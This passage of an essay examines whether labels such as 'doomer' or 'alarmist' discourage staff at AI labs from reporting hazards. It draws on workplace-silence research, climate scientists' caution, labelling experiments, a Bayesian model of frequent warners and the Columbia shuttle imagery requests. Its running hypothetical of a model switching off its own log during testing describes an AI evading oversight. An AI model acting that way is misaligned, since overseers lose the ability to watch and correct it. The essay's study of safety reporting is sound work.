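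In the interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many scenarios the scientists' own best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of the panel's reports, thought both had played down the extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly because industry had vilified the lead author of a key chapter in 1995, which made others more careful.

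Brysse and colleagues also describe how NASA scientists warned in 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". The mockery may have caused this caution, but so may the failed forecast, which would have embarrassed NASA even if no one had mocked it.

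Brysse and colleagues distinguish softening from ordinary scientific care by looking at the direction of the errors. Scientists who feared only being wrong should have overestimated about as often as they underestimated. If nearly all their errors were underestimates, they must have found it worse to overstate a danger than to understate it. A lab could test its own reports the same way by checking, a year later, whether hazards that staff described as minor turned out worse more often than those described as serious turned out better.

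Even in climate science, fear of the label probably explains only part of the caution. Brysse and colleagues point out that the pattern extends beyond the United States, where political attacks on climate scientists were fiercest. They attribute much of it to science's own ideals of restraint and dispassion, which have the same effect as fear of critics. A climate scientist writing on the climate research blog RealClimate was unconvinced by the whole thesis and thought the examples showed a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning. The panel's 2007 report fits either account. It left future changes in the speed of Antarctic ice out of its sea-level estimates because the available models handled them badly. The authors defended this as the best judgement possible at the time, but it also produced a less alarming number.

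Lab researchers are trained as scientists not to overstate their results, so a cautious memo from one of them is weak evidence that she feared anything. If her data come from 200 runs, she may simply not want to claim more than those runs can support.

### Thinking that nobody else is worried

An engineer may also keep quiet because she wrongly believes she is the only one worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but each thinks the others hold a different one.

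The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the board of a small public health group in Denver in the 1990s. After the city refused to legalise needle exchange, one outspoken member proposed breaking the law and offering it anyway. The eight others were uncomfortable, but they sat through months of meetings about how to carry out the plan because each saw nobody else object. When the vice president, Mary Seawell, finally said what she thought, several others quickly agreed with her.

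Corporate boards may have the same problem. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors of more than 200 mid-sized public corporations. When a company was doing badly, its directors were likely to keep their doubts to themselves if the rest of the board was also quiet. Westphal and Bednar argue that directors underestimate how many of their colleagues share their concerns. The problem was worse on boards whose members had few friendships with each other and came from different backgrounds.

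These people stayed quiet without a label, but a label could make the problem worse by giving everyone who is worried a reason to look calm. Suppose six members of a ten-person team privately find the logging result alarming but say nothing. Each of the six sees nine calm colleagues and concludes that she would be the team's only doomer. In the earlier calculation, she would put the chance of a label at 0.3 when it may be nearer 0.1. If she knew that five colleagues shared her alarm, she would see that the label would be unlikely to single her out.

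Two pieces of evidence suggest that this may not happen very often. The first is from Milliken and colleagues' interviews, in which 26 of the 34 people who had felt unable to speak indicated that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uneasy about raising it. The researchers counted these answers only when the person gave some basis for the belief, such as a colleague's private remark. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said a woman at an internet consultancy. Nobody interviewed the colleagues to check, but most of the 34 kept quiet even though they believed they were not alone.

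*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers who work on language and AI, asking for their own opinions and for a prediction of how many others would agree. Fifty-eight percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for the field, and the average prediction was also close to an even split. So the researchers apparently didn't misjudge their colleagues about whether AGI was worth worrying about, though they were badly wrong about each other on other subjects. For example, only 17% thought that making existing methods bigger would solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average prediction was 47%.

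The survey is limited as evidence about labs because it took place before ChatGPT and 73% of the respondents were academics. An accurate average can also hide many guesses that were far too high or too low. And lab employees who share their estimates of p(doom) probably know one another's general views quite well, but may not know whether a colleague is worried about last week's test, so they could still hold false beliefs about how colleagues view a specific hazard.

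### Limits of the interviews

Milliken and colleagues' study is the main evidence here that people stay quiet for fear of a label, but it is based on only 40 interviews. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample, the true share of employees who would mention that fear could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. They were actually relatively young and inexperienced business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors. The researchers note that older employees might be more comfortable speaking up, or might have more to lose.

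The reasons people gave are also recollections, sometimes of decisions made years before. A person may not remember why she kept quiet, or may prefer a flattering explanation. The researchers suspect that their interviewees understated how often they were silent, since MBA students like to think of themselves as outspoken. That would affect the 85% figure more than the ranking of the reasons.

None of the interviewees worked at an AI company, and the labels they feared were not "doomer" or "decel". Engineers at a frontier lab have skills that rival companies badly want, so they might be bolder than a junior accountant. They also work on a technology that some of their colleagues think could kill everyone, a risk that nobody in the 2003 sample had to weigh against being labeled.

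The most serious gap is that Milliken and colleagues did not measure the effect of any label. They asked people why they had kept quiet, but did not ask those who spoke up whether they had been just as afraid of a label.

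## What have later studies of employee silence found?

Since Milliken and colleagues' 40 interviews, researchers have asked thousands of employees how safe they feel and how much they keep to themselves. The results support the general idea that people stay quiet because speaking up feels risky. They provide much less evidence about labels, because most of these studies combine the fear of being labeled with other fears, such as losing a promotion.

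### Fear compared with futility

In the 2003 interviews, fear of a label (30%) and a sense of futility (25%) were almost equally common. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) combined the results of 162 papers in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* and found a much wider gap between fear and futility. They compared psychological safety with "perceived impact", the belief that speaking up will change something, which is roughly the opposite of futility.

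Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper with the same title, gives the detailed figures. Psychological safety accounted for 85% of the differences in silence that the researchers' model could explain, and perceived impact for only 11%. Of the explained differences in voice, perceived impact accounted for 67% and psychological safety for 28%. The model may explain only a modest part of why people differ, so these figures do not mean that fear causes 85% of silence. Psychological safety also covers more than labels, since a team can feel unsafe because the boss fires people who disagree.

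Sherf and colleagues also found that voice and silence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.15, so how often people speak up would explain only about 2% of the differences in how much they withhold. The two can vary separately because employees notice different numbers of concerns. Over six months, one engineer might raise nine concerns and hide three, while a colleague who noticed nothing raises none and hides none. A lab that counted hazard reports to find out whether mockery was silencing people could easily be misled, because the team that reports the most might also withhold the most.

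The researchers also followed a group of employees for six months to check whether feeling safe and influential comes before speaking up or follows from it. How much people spoke up or kept quiet did not predict how safe or influential they felt later, which suggests that the feelings come first. This is better evidence of cause than a single survey, but the researchers did not change anyone's sense of safety, and a new manager could have altered both the feelings and the behaviour. There is also less evidence on silence, with about 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for speaking up.

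In the inequality p × b > c, a higher chance of making a difference (p) can make up for greater personal harm (c). If Sherf and colleagues are right, it may not fully do so. A lab that visibly acted on reports would probably get more of them, but it might still not get the ones people were afraid to make.

Some employees may stay silent because they are exhausted. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 84 studies covering 34,975 people, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a pattern of more silence and less voice. Burnout may make people less willing to speak up, or holding things back may wear them out.

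### Rules that people follow without thinking

Many people may not weigh risks and benefits when deciding whether to speak up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies of beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They first interviewed people at a large corporation, who were reluctant to offer even suggestions that would plainly help the company. They then used surveys to see how common the underlying beliefs were.

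A blog post, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five beliefs. In plainer words, they are:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You don't go over your boss's head.
- You don't embarrass your boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for you.

Knowing whether people held these beliefs helped the researchers predict whether they would stay silent. But people can hold such a belief without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place".

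The researcher who saw a model switch off its log nine days before its release needed two weeks to be sure of her finding. If she had followed the rule about waiting for solid data, she would have spoken up five days after the launch, even if nobody at the company had ever mocked anyone.

None of the five rules mentions name-calling, although the last one could include it. A label might still strengthen the rule about data if newcomers who hear someone called "alarmist" learn that raising an unproven worry is bad manners, but this is a guess. If employees bring these rules from earlier jobs, they could stay silent even after a lab stops using the word.

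### Rank and managers

Low rank or inexperience was the most common single reason in the 2003 interviews. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan studied a related cause, feeling powerless compared with others at work. They used a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. Morrison and See report in *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* that people who felt powerless were more likely to withhold concerns, but the effect was weaker when they thought their supervisor was open to input.

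The experiment is valuable because surveys alone can't show that powerlessness causes silence, but its participants weren't risking their careers. Powerlessness also combines two reasons for silence, because powerless people are easier to punish and less likely to change anything. A junior researcher at a frontier lab may have only the second reason, because a rival lab would gladly hire her.

Peng (2026), in *Mapping the Recent Evidence on Employee Silence*, reviewed 93 studies published between 2020 and 2025. The causes of silence with the most consistent support were destructive leaders and bad treatment at work, such as bullying, ostracism, gossip and unfairness. Personality was a weaker and less consistent predictor. Ostracism and gossip resemble what Milliken and colleagues' interviewees expected to happen to someone with a bad label, so a label might do harm by leading to such treatment.

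Peng graded how consistently studies supported each cause, not how large its effect was. Of the 93 studies, 85 were quantitative, and they relied heavily on questionnaires that people answered once, about themselves. Someone having a bad month might describe both her boss and her own behaviour more negatively than usual, which would make the two look connected.

More than half of the studies took place in Asia, and Peng's breakdown by sector has no separate category for technology companies. Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck published a study of voice and silence in one technology company in 2026, but there appears to be no published survey of silence among staff at frontier labs.

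### Suggesting an improvement and warning of harm

Researchers call suggestions, such as "We could test the model faster if we ran the tasks in parallel", promotive voice, and warnings, such as "The model is turning off its log", prohibitive voice. A hazard report is nearly always prohibitive. Warnings are usually less welcome than suggestions because they imply that someone has made a mistake or missed something, and they may delay work that others want to finish.

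Liang, Farh and Farh tested the distinction between warnings and suggestions in 2012 by surveying 239 retail employees in China twice. Psychological safety was the best predictor of later warnings, while a felt obligation to improve things was the best predictor of later suggestions. Psych Safety, summarising a 2023 review by Morrison, notes that giving a warning makes people more anxious, whereas making a suggestion makes them prouder. An older questionnaire that many researchers used did not separate warnings from suggestions. Because the two differ, a lab learns little about whether its staff would report a hazard from hearing that they feel free to share ideas.

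Sherf and colleagues argue that someone who gives a warning takes a personal risk to protect the group, and so must believe the warning will do some good. They therefore disagree that fear is the main influence on whether people give warnings. Their argument doesn't contradict the Chinese survey, which compared psychological safety with obligation and self-esteem but not with perceived impact. An engineer may well need to feel both that she is safe and that someone will listen.

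The study closest to hazard reporting is small. In *Staying silent about safety issues*, Manapragada and Bruk-Lee (2016) asked 26 people, about three-quarters of them in healthcare, to describe times when they saw a safety problem at work and did not speak up. The researchers collected 46 incidents and dropped five that were irrelevant or hard to classify. A person could have more than one reason for staying silent about an incident.

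| Reason for silence about a safety problem | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| The problem seemed minor or harmless | 39% |
| Time pressure, or not part of the job | 24% |
| Effect on oneself or one's image | 20% |
| Unsupportive managers or workplace habits | 20% |
| Sympathy for others, or the effect on them | 15% |
| Effect on working relationships | 10% |

One man had seen a nurse move a patient without a gait belt, a strap that helps to prevent falls. He worried that his colleagues would think "this person is just reporting everything". He knew of a specific hazard and feared the reputation he would get for reporting it, much as the hypothesis describes. But he also said that nurses could decide for themselves what was safe, so he might have kept quiet even without that fear.

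Concern about image was a much less common reason for silence than the belief that the problem was minor. Manapragada and Bruk-Lee suggest that people who face dangerous situations every day may judge smaller safety problems to be minor by comparison. The same could happen to staff at an AI lab who often see models misbehave. But interviewees may also have called a hazard minor to excuse not reporting it. The study interviewed 26 volunteers, recruited through flyers and personal contacts, so it can't show how common each reason is elsewhere.

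### The Massey survey on fear of labels

Randhawa (2017) reports in *An investigation into factors relating to speaking up in the workplace*, a master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, that a survey of 240 people "confirmed that employees may not speak up out of fear of being labelled".

Randhawa's thesis can't show how much fear of a bad image contributed to silence, because it gives no separate results for the two relevant survey questions. One asked people whether they kept quiet "to protect my image or reputation", but Randhawa averaged the answers with those to other questions, such as whether they were unsure what to say or expected someone else to speak. She grouped the other question, about not wanting to be "viewed as causing problems", with reasons that included sparing people's feelings.

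Its figures are more informative about managers. Employees with more supportive supervisors reported less silence out of fear, with a standardised coefficient of −0.31. An employee who scored a standard deviation higher on supervisor support than a colleague, but was alike in the other respects she measured, would score about a third of a standard deviation lower on silence. The link with self-esteem was about half as strong, at −0.16.

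Randhawa recruited people through her own contacts and then through theirs, so the sample may not resemble New Zealand's workforce. The sample size is also unclear. It is 240 people in the abstract and 255 complete responses in the results section, but the table of respondents lists 395 men and women, perhaps because it includes incomplete responses.

The most useful evidence in the thesis is a comment from one respondent, who had told a manager about problems with a new process. The manager called the respondent difficult and negative, supervised them closely and moved them to an isolated desk. "I did not speak up again and neither did anyone else," the respondent wrote. In this case silence did follow a label, even among colleagues who had not been labelled. But the manager also punished the respondent, and the punishment may have frightened the others more than the label did.

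### Scientists who avoid sounding alarmed

In climate research, unlike in workplace surveys, anyone can compare what scientists predicted with what happened. Besides the 2001 sea-level forecast, Brysse and colleagues cite a review by an international group of scientists, which found that summer sea ice in the Arctic was melting much faster than any of the models used for the UN panel's 2007 report had simulated. They also point out that the panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

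The record is mixed. Brysse and colleagues discuss a comparison by Roger Pielke Jr., which found that the panel's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. The panel also made somewhat stronger claims about hurricanes than a later group of ten experts did. Some of the underestimates are connected, because ice sheets that melt faster than expected also make the sea rise faster than expected. Two wrong forecasts may therefore come from one mistake about ice. With so few independent cases, it is hard to be sure that there is a bias at all.

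If scientists do lean towards caution, fear of being called "alarmist" may not be the cause. Brysse and colleagues looked for the same caution in a debate free of pressure from industry or politicians, and found it in the argument over what killed the dinosaurs. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a giant meteorite was responsible. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist, thought his colleagues favoured whichever explanation caused "minimum astonishment".

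This comparison is imperfect, because the geologists may also have feared something like a label, though from colleagues rather than outsiders. Brysse and colleagues write that geologists had long associated sudden catastrophes with religion and miracles, and considered such explanations unscientific. They also argue that scientists depend on their reputation among their peers, and that a dramatic claim puts it at risk. The distinction between colleagues and outsiders matters for a lab, since some critics of AI safety also compare it to a religion, and an engineer probably cares more about her teammates' opinion than about a columnist's.

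Statistical habits also discourage researchers from speaking up. Scientists conventionally require strong evidence before they announce an effect, which reduces false alarms but means they miss some real effects. That is sensible when waiting does little harm. But a lab researcher who held a safety finding to the same standard might say nothing about a fault that was probably real.

Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more cautious than individuals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, while some individual scientists soon afterwards estimated up to two metres. A safety report that six people must approve could similarly lose its most worrying sentence. Brysse and colleagues also suggest, without having tested it, that women may be penalised more for sounding alarmed because colleagues are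 quicker to dismiss them as emotional.

Mockery could also make some people more outspoken. Brysse and colleagues note that many scientists dislike conventional wisdom and that outside pressure may make some of them more defiant. If a label silenced some people and made others more outspoken, a study that looked only at the average would find little effect.

### Has anyone tested a particular word?

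Apparently nobody has measured how much a specific word, such as "doomer" or "troublemaker", changes the chance that an employee reports a problem. Even very large surveys are too coarse to measure this. In *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (2021), Knoll, Götz and colleagues surveyed 8,222 employees in 33 countries about four motives for staying silent: fear, resignation, protecting others and self-interest. Their definition of fear covers both being labelled a troublemaker and damage to careers and relationships.

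Some employees keep quiet out of self-interest, either to protect an advantage or to avoid extra work, and this motive is easy to overlook. An engineer who knows that reporting a fault will give her two more weeks of testing has a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to her reputation.

No single study seems to have measured the separate effects of fear for one's image, futility, rank and the manager's behaviour on silence. The closest figures for image are the shares of people or incidents in which it came up, which were 30% in the 2003 interviews and 20% in the study of safety problems. Neither figure shows how many of those people would have spoken up without that fear.

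A frontier lab could easily afford an experiment on the effect of a single word. Suppose 60% of people normally report an ambiguous fault, but only 50% do after overhearing a colleague being mocked as a doomer. By the usual statistical formula, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or 780 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice the median sample of 349 in the studies Peng reviewed.

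## Do labels change how a warning is received?

When an engineer reports a hazard, her manager may hold the warning against her even if nobody calls her a doomer, so a label matters at this stage only if it makes the manager's reaction worse. No study appears to have examined how managers treat hazard reports from people they consider doomers. The closest evidence comes from management research on employees who object and psychology experiments on disparaged people and claims.

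### How managers rate people who challenge them

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares two ways of speaking up. Challenging voice aims to change an accepted policy or practice, and supportive voice defends one. An engineer who asks for a two-week launch delay is using challenging voice, because the launch date is already company policy.

The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises the three studies in the paper. The first covered 281 restaurant managers and the supervisors who rated their work. Supervisors gave better ratings to managers who mostly supported existing policy and more often rated those who challenged it as poor performers. Two later experiments make it less likely that the ratings differed only because people who are bad at their jobs complain more. In one, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and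 read about an employee who either challenged or supported a practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a small chain of bookshops. Challengers again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

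A lower rating hurts the engineer, but the lack of support for her idea could stop a hazard report. Nobody in these studies called the challengers names, so managers seem to discount challenges even without a label.

NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) reports similar results from a field study and an experiment. Leaders felt more threatened by employees who challenged them and were less inclined to give them power, whereas they took support as a sign of shared goals. The researchers also predicted that a challenge would seem less threatening from someone who often helped the leader, and most of their predictions held up. An engineer who has spent a year helping her boss ship products may suffer less for objecting than a colleague who only ever objects.

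A challenge can be a suggestion or a warning, and the two seem to have different consequences. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) pooled earlier studies and found that employees who made more suggestions tended to have better job performance, while those who gave more warnings tended to have worse. This may help explain why, as Burris et al. (2022) describe, some researchers find that speaking up improves a person's ratings while others expect managers to retaliate. Because the pooled result is a correlation, it could mean that managers mark people down for giving warnings, or that struggling employees run into more problems to warn about.

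Managers have to notice a warning before they can support or reject it. *Who says there's a problem?* (MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) studied 55 leaders and 214 of their employees, using specific messages about a typical work situation. Leaders showed more interest in warnings from high-ranking employees they were not close to, and employees who got on well with their leader were less likely to send warnings. Both findings contradicted the researchers' predictions. MacMillan and colleagues suggest that organisations have "opaque zones", where employees rarely warn and leaders wouldn't listen if they did. A junior researcher at an AI lab could be in one of these zones before anyone has formed a view of her opinions about AI.

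One manager's reaction can also affect what others think. In an example from *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a manager who feels threatened rejects an employee's suggestion, and co-workers then think less of the employee. But Nieberle and Fladerer complain that researchers use "endorsement" for several different responses by managers. A manager who dislikes the idea of a delay might still quietly ask someone to rerun a test, so low endorsement doesn't always mean the warning failed.

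### Disliking the messenger

People who work on safety may also irritate their colleagues because their concern can sound like an accusation. If a researcher says that a model is too dangerous to release, the people who built it may feel they are being called reckless.

Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, studied this kind of resentment among meat eaters toward vegetarians. They first asked 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more a student expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −0.52).

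In a second study, 255 students rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. Some first said how moral they thought vegetarians would consider them, and the others answered that question afterwards. Students who had first thought about being judged gave harsher ratings, 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher was worse. The difference was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but only the order of the questions differed between the groups.

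The meat eaters also overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up with 67 people, they expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14 on a scale from −3 to +3, but the vegetarians' actual average rating was −0.33. Capabilities researchers at a lab may likewise overestimate the safety team's contempt for them.

In Minson and Monin's study, students who rated vegetarians after being made to feel judged were harsher about them but, if anything, slightly less enthusiastic about eating meat than students who gave their ratings first. The difference in enthusiasm was small enough to be chance until the researchers adjusted for how each student had rated vegetarians. They then asked 37 more students about meat without making them feel judged, and their answers resembled those of the harsher group. Perhaps the students who rated vegetarians before feeling judged had no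 chance to hit back, and defended meat more strongly instead. Minson and Monin suggest that the harsher students, having already insulted the messenger, may have "felt less urge to also burn the message". They had not predicted this and call it tentative. If it is right, a manager who jokes about doomers might then read their report more calmly.

An earlier experiment they describe is more worrying for labs. Participants looked at a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious culprit was the only Black man. People who only watched liked someone who called the task offensive and refused to choose a suspect more than someone who accused the Black man. But people who had already accused him disliked the person who refused. By analogy, an executive who has already approved a release may resent an engineer who objects to it, while a director who has not yet voted might admire her.

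A 2013 paper by Nadia Bashir, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues found that a stereotype can make people less receptive to a message as well as to the person delivering it. According to the passage quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*, people were less motivated to adopt green habits when a "typical" environmentalist recommended them than when the person was an "atypical" environmentalist or was not described. The second comparison suggests that the stereotype itself reduced their motivation. An engineer who fits her colleagues' picture of a doomer might therefore persuade fewer of them than someone with the same data who doesn't.

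Some stereotypes of activists are positive, though, and the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) advises organisers of social movements to make use of them. Colleagues might think a doomer is gloomy but also unusually careful. Believing a fact also differs from adopting a habit. People can reject recycling because they don't want to resemble the person recommending it, but a manager who doubts that a model switched off its log in 11 of 200 runs can ask to see the runs.

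### Does a label make a claim less believable?

The most direct tests of a disparaging label concern "conspiracy theory", a phrase politicians often use to dismiss accusations. Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, expected the label to reduce belief in a claim but found no sign that it did.

In the first experiment, 150 Americans used a five-point scale to rate how likely various claims were. Some of the claims were speculative and others described real events, such as the US government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. Wood called the claims "conspiracy theories" for 67 people and "ideas" for the other 83. The average rating of the speculative claims was 2.46 in both groups.

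Participants in Wood's first experiment might have made up their minds years before, so the second used an invented scandal. In it, 802 Americans read a news article about accusations that Canada's governing party had misused public money in an election campaign. Half saw a headline containing the phrase "corruption allegations", and half saw one containing "conspiracy theories". On a seven-point scale, average belief in the accusations was 4.89 with the first headline and 4.81 with the second, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

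Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021) replicated the finding in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*. They repeated the first experiment with 170 people and added questions about whether others would ridicule or dismiss each claim. Only one comparison showed a difference, which could easily have been chance given the number of comparisons. The difference disappeared when they excluded 43 people who misremembered what the study had called the claims. Of those 43, 42 had read about "ideas" but remembered "conspiracy theories", apparently supplying the label themselves.

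Douglas and colleagues then asked whether disbelief comes before the label. In a study of 199 people, those who believed a claim less were more willing to call it a conspiracy theory. In two experiments with about 150 people each, the researchers varied how believable the claims were, and participants preferred the label for the less believable ones. A manager may likewise call an engineer an alarmist because he has already decided that her 11 runs don't matter. In that case, persuading him to drop the word wouldn't help her report.

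Other labels do change belief. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) describes an experiment in which labelling an online post "False" lowered belief in its main claims by 0.23 standard deviations, and labelling it "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Both labels imply that something is wrong with the content. "Alarmist" implies this more than "doomer" does, so it might lower belief in a report more, even though it sounds milder.

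Wood's experiments also leave out much of office life. The participants were anonymous, had nothing at stake and saw the phrase applied to a claim, while "doomer" describes a person the listener may know. Wood suggests that the conspiracy label may still hurt people's opinion of whoever makes the claim, and *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* cites research in which people saw conspiracists as gullible, crazy and dishonest. *Call it a conspiracy* (2024) adds that the label may make people less willing to voice a belief even if it doesn't weaken the belief. A team lead could therefore be convinced by the engineer's finding and still not want to repeat it to an executive.

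### When discounting a frequent warner is reasonable

A listener can trust some people's warnings less than others' without being prejudiced. Someone who warns about nearly everything gives little information with each warning, and a sensible manager takes that into account.

Suppose 1% of the odd results that turn up in testing are real hazards. A worrier reports 90% of the real ones, but also 30% of the harmless ones. A colleague who rarely worries reports only 50% of the real hazards and 2% of the harmless results. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a result the worrier has reported is a real hazard:

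(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.306 ≈ 2.9%

For the colleague, the same calculation gives 0.005 / 0.0248, or about 20%. The table shows what each would report from the same 10,000 odd results, 100 of which were real hazards.

| Who reports | Real hazards reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 90 | 2,970 | 2.9% |
| Rarely worried colleague | 50 | 198 | 20.2% |
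| Both sets of reports combined | 140 | 3,168 | 4.2% |

The manager is right to be far more alarmed by the colleague's report, but the worrier's report may still deserve a response. Suppose that missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as having to run a check, and that a check always finds the hazard in time. Ignoring a report with a 2.9% chance of being right is then, on average, 29 times as bad as checking it (0.029 × 1,000 = 29), so the check is well worth running.

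At those costs, the lab should check every odd result, whether or not anyone reports it, because even a 1% chance of a hazard has an expected cost of 10. Reports matter more when checks are expensive. If a check delays a launch and costs 50, it is worth doing only when the chance of a hazard is above 5%. In that case, the manager should act on the colleague's report and set aside the worrier's unless other evidence supports it.

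A manager who has stopped listening to the worrier loses two kinds of useful information. If she and the colleague independently report the same result, the chance that it is a real hazard rises from 20% to about 43%. If she sees a result and isn't worried, the chance falls to about 0.14%, compared with 0.5% when the colleague isn't worried.

### When a label replaces the record

These calculations depend on knowing how often each person has been right, which a label can hide. Suppose the worrier and her rarely worried colleague both think AI may well end in catastrophe, and their manager thinks of both as doomers. He remembers that doomers' warnings usually come to nothing, but not whose warnings they were. If he can't tell which of the two a report came from, it has a 4.2% chance of being right (last row of the table). If a check costs 50, he will ignore both people. He will be right about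 most of the worrier's reports, but he will also dismiss the colleague's, which had a 20% chance of being right. Over the 10,000 results, checking only the colleague's 248 reports would have cost 12,400 and prevented losses of 50,000.

The manager can learn little about how well the colleague reads test logs from her views about the future of AI. He can learn much more from her past reports, and a lab could track how many of them turned out to be right. For a new manager who knows nothing about her, the label may be better than no information, especially if the people who use it have worked with her. But if four people call her an alarmist because one of them said it first, he may mistake one person's opinion for four independent ones.

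A manager who discounts an engineer's warnings may also never learn that they were right. When the manager ignores a report, nobody runs the check that might have confirmed it, so the engineer's record never improves. Even when the team acts on her warning and fixes a fault before it causes harm, people may remember only that she predicted trouble and none came.

### The cost of false alarms

People who roll their eyes at frequent warnings have a good argument, and the table supports it. The worrier raises 33 false alarms for every real hazard. If each check took one researcher two weeks, her false alarms would take up about 114 years of work. If each check cost 50, checking all her reports would cost 153,000 and prevent only 90,000 in losses. At that cost, the lab would do better to ignore her than to check everything, and better still to help her tell real hazards from false alarms.

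Leaders also face so many demands that attending to one message means neglecting another, as MacMillan and colleagues point out. A false alarm can therefore lead them to miss a real warning from somebody else. It can reduce trust too, as NASA found when its forecast of an Arctic ozone hole proved wrong. If an engineer's warning turns out to be false, her manager has a reason other than stigma to doubt her the next time she asks for a delay.

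Colleagues have to be free to tell an employee who raises a warning that she is exaggerating. If a lab punished people for calling a report alarmist, employees who thought a warning was wrong might keep quiet for the same reasons that others don't report hazards. These skeptics may already be at a disadvantage in a cautious team, where doubting a safety test means challenging accepted practice. Burris's results suggest that managers will see them as less loyal for making such challenges.

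Sceptics can make their case without a label, and it is usually more useful when they do. An engineer who hears "The rewritten tasks had a bug, so those 11 runs mean nothing" can test that claim the same afternoon, but "She's a doomer" gives her nothing to test. The trouble with a rule against such words is that people sometimes mix labels with technical objections. A colleague who blurts out "that's alarmist" may have a good technical reason and give it if asked.

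## What stopped the warnings about the space shuttle Columbia?

Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, while it was still in orbit, engineers suspected that debris had damaged its wing and asked their managers to get pictures. One manager reportedly declined to pass on the warning, saying that he refused to be a "Chicken Little", the folk-tale bird who thinks the sky is falling. It is rare to find a case in which someone cited a mocking label when declining to pass on a warning. Accident investigators later traced the engineers' requests day by day, so it is possible to judge how much the manager's answer mattered.

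### The foam strike

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing roughly 1.7 pounds broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 500 miles an hour. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam breached the heat protection on the wing's front edge. The shuttle flew almost normally in orbit, but when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

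Engineers who review launch film had spotted the strike the morning after take-off. Foam often came off the tank, but a NASA teaching case (2013) notes that this was only the seventh known loss from that spot and that nobody had seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent. No camera showed what the foam had done to the wing, and one that might have helped was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained.

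Engineers from NASA and two contractors, Boeing and United Space Alliance, formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, co-led it. Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, a reprint of part of the board's report, describes the team's main tool, a computer program called Crater that predicted how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's protective tiles. The Boeing engineer who ran it had used it only twice before, and the foam had about 400 times the volume of the debris used to test the program.

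The computer program Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated damage from small debris. They needed a picture of the wing to find out whether they were right.

### The requests for pictures

Military satellites or telescopes could have photographed the shuttle, and engineers asked for pictures through three routes. On 17 January Bob Page, who led the film reviewers, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager. On 21 January a United Space Alliance manager whose staff were worried called Lambert Austin, another NASA manager. That afternoon Rocha emailed Paul Shack, who managed the shuttle engineering office, to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" an outside agency for help. He warned that without better pictures the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

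Hale and Austin both contacted the military, which began to make plans. On 22 January Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the group in charge of the flight, about the request. According to the board's reconstruction, Ham asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None said yes, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

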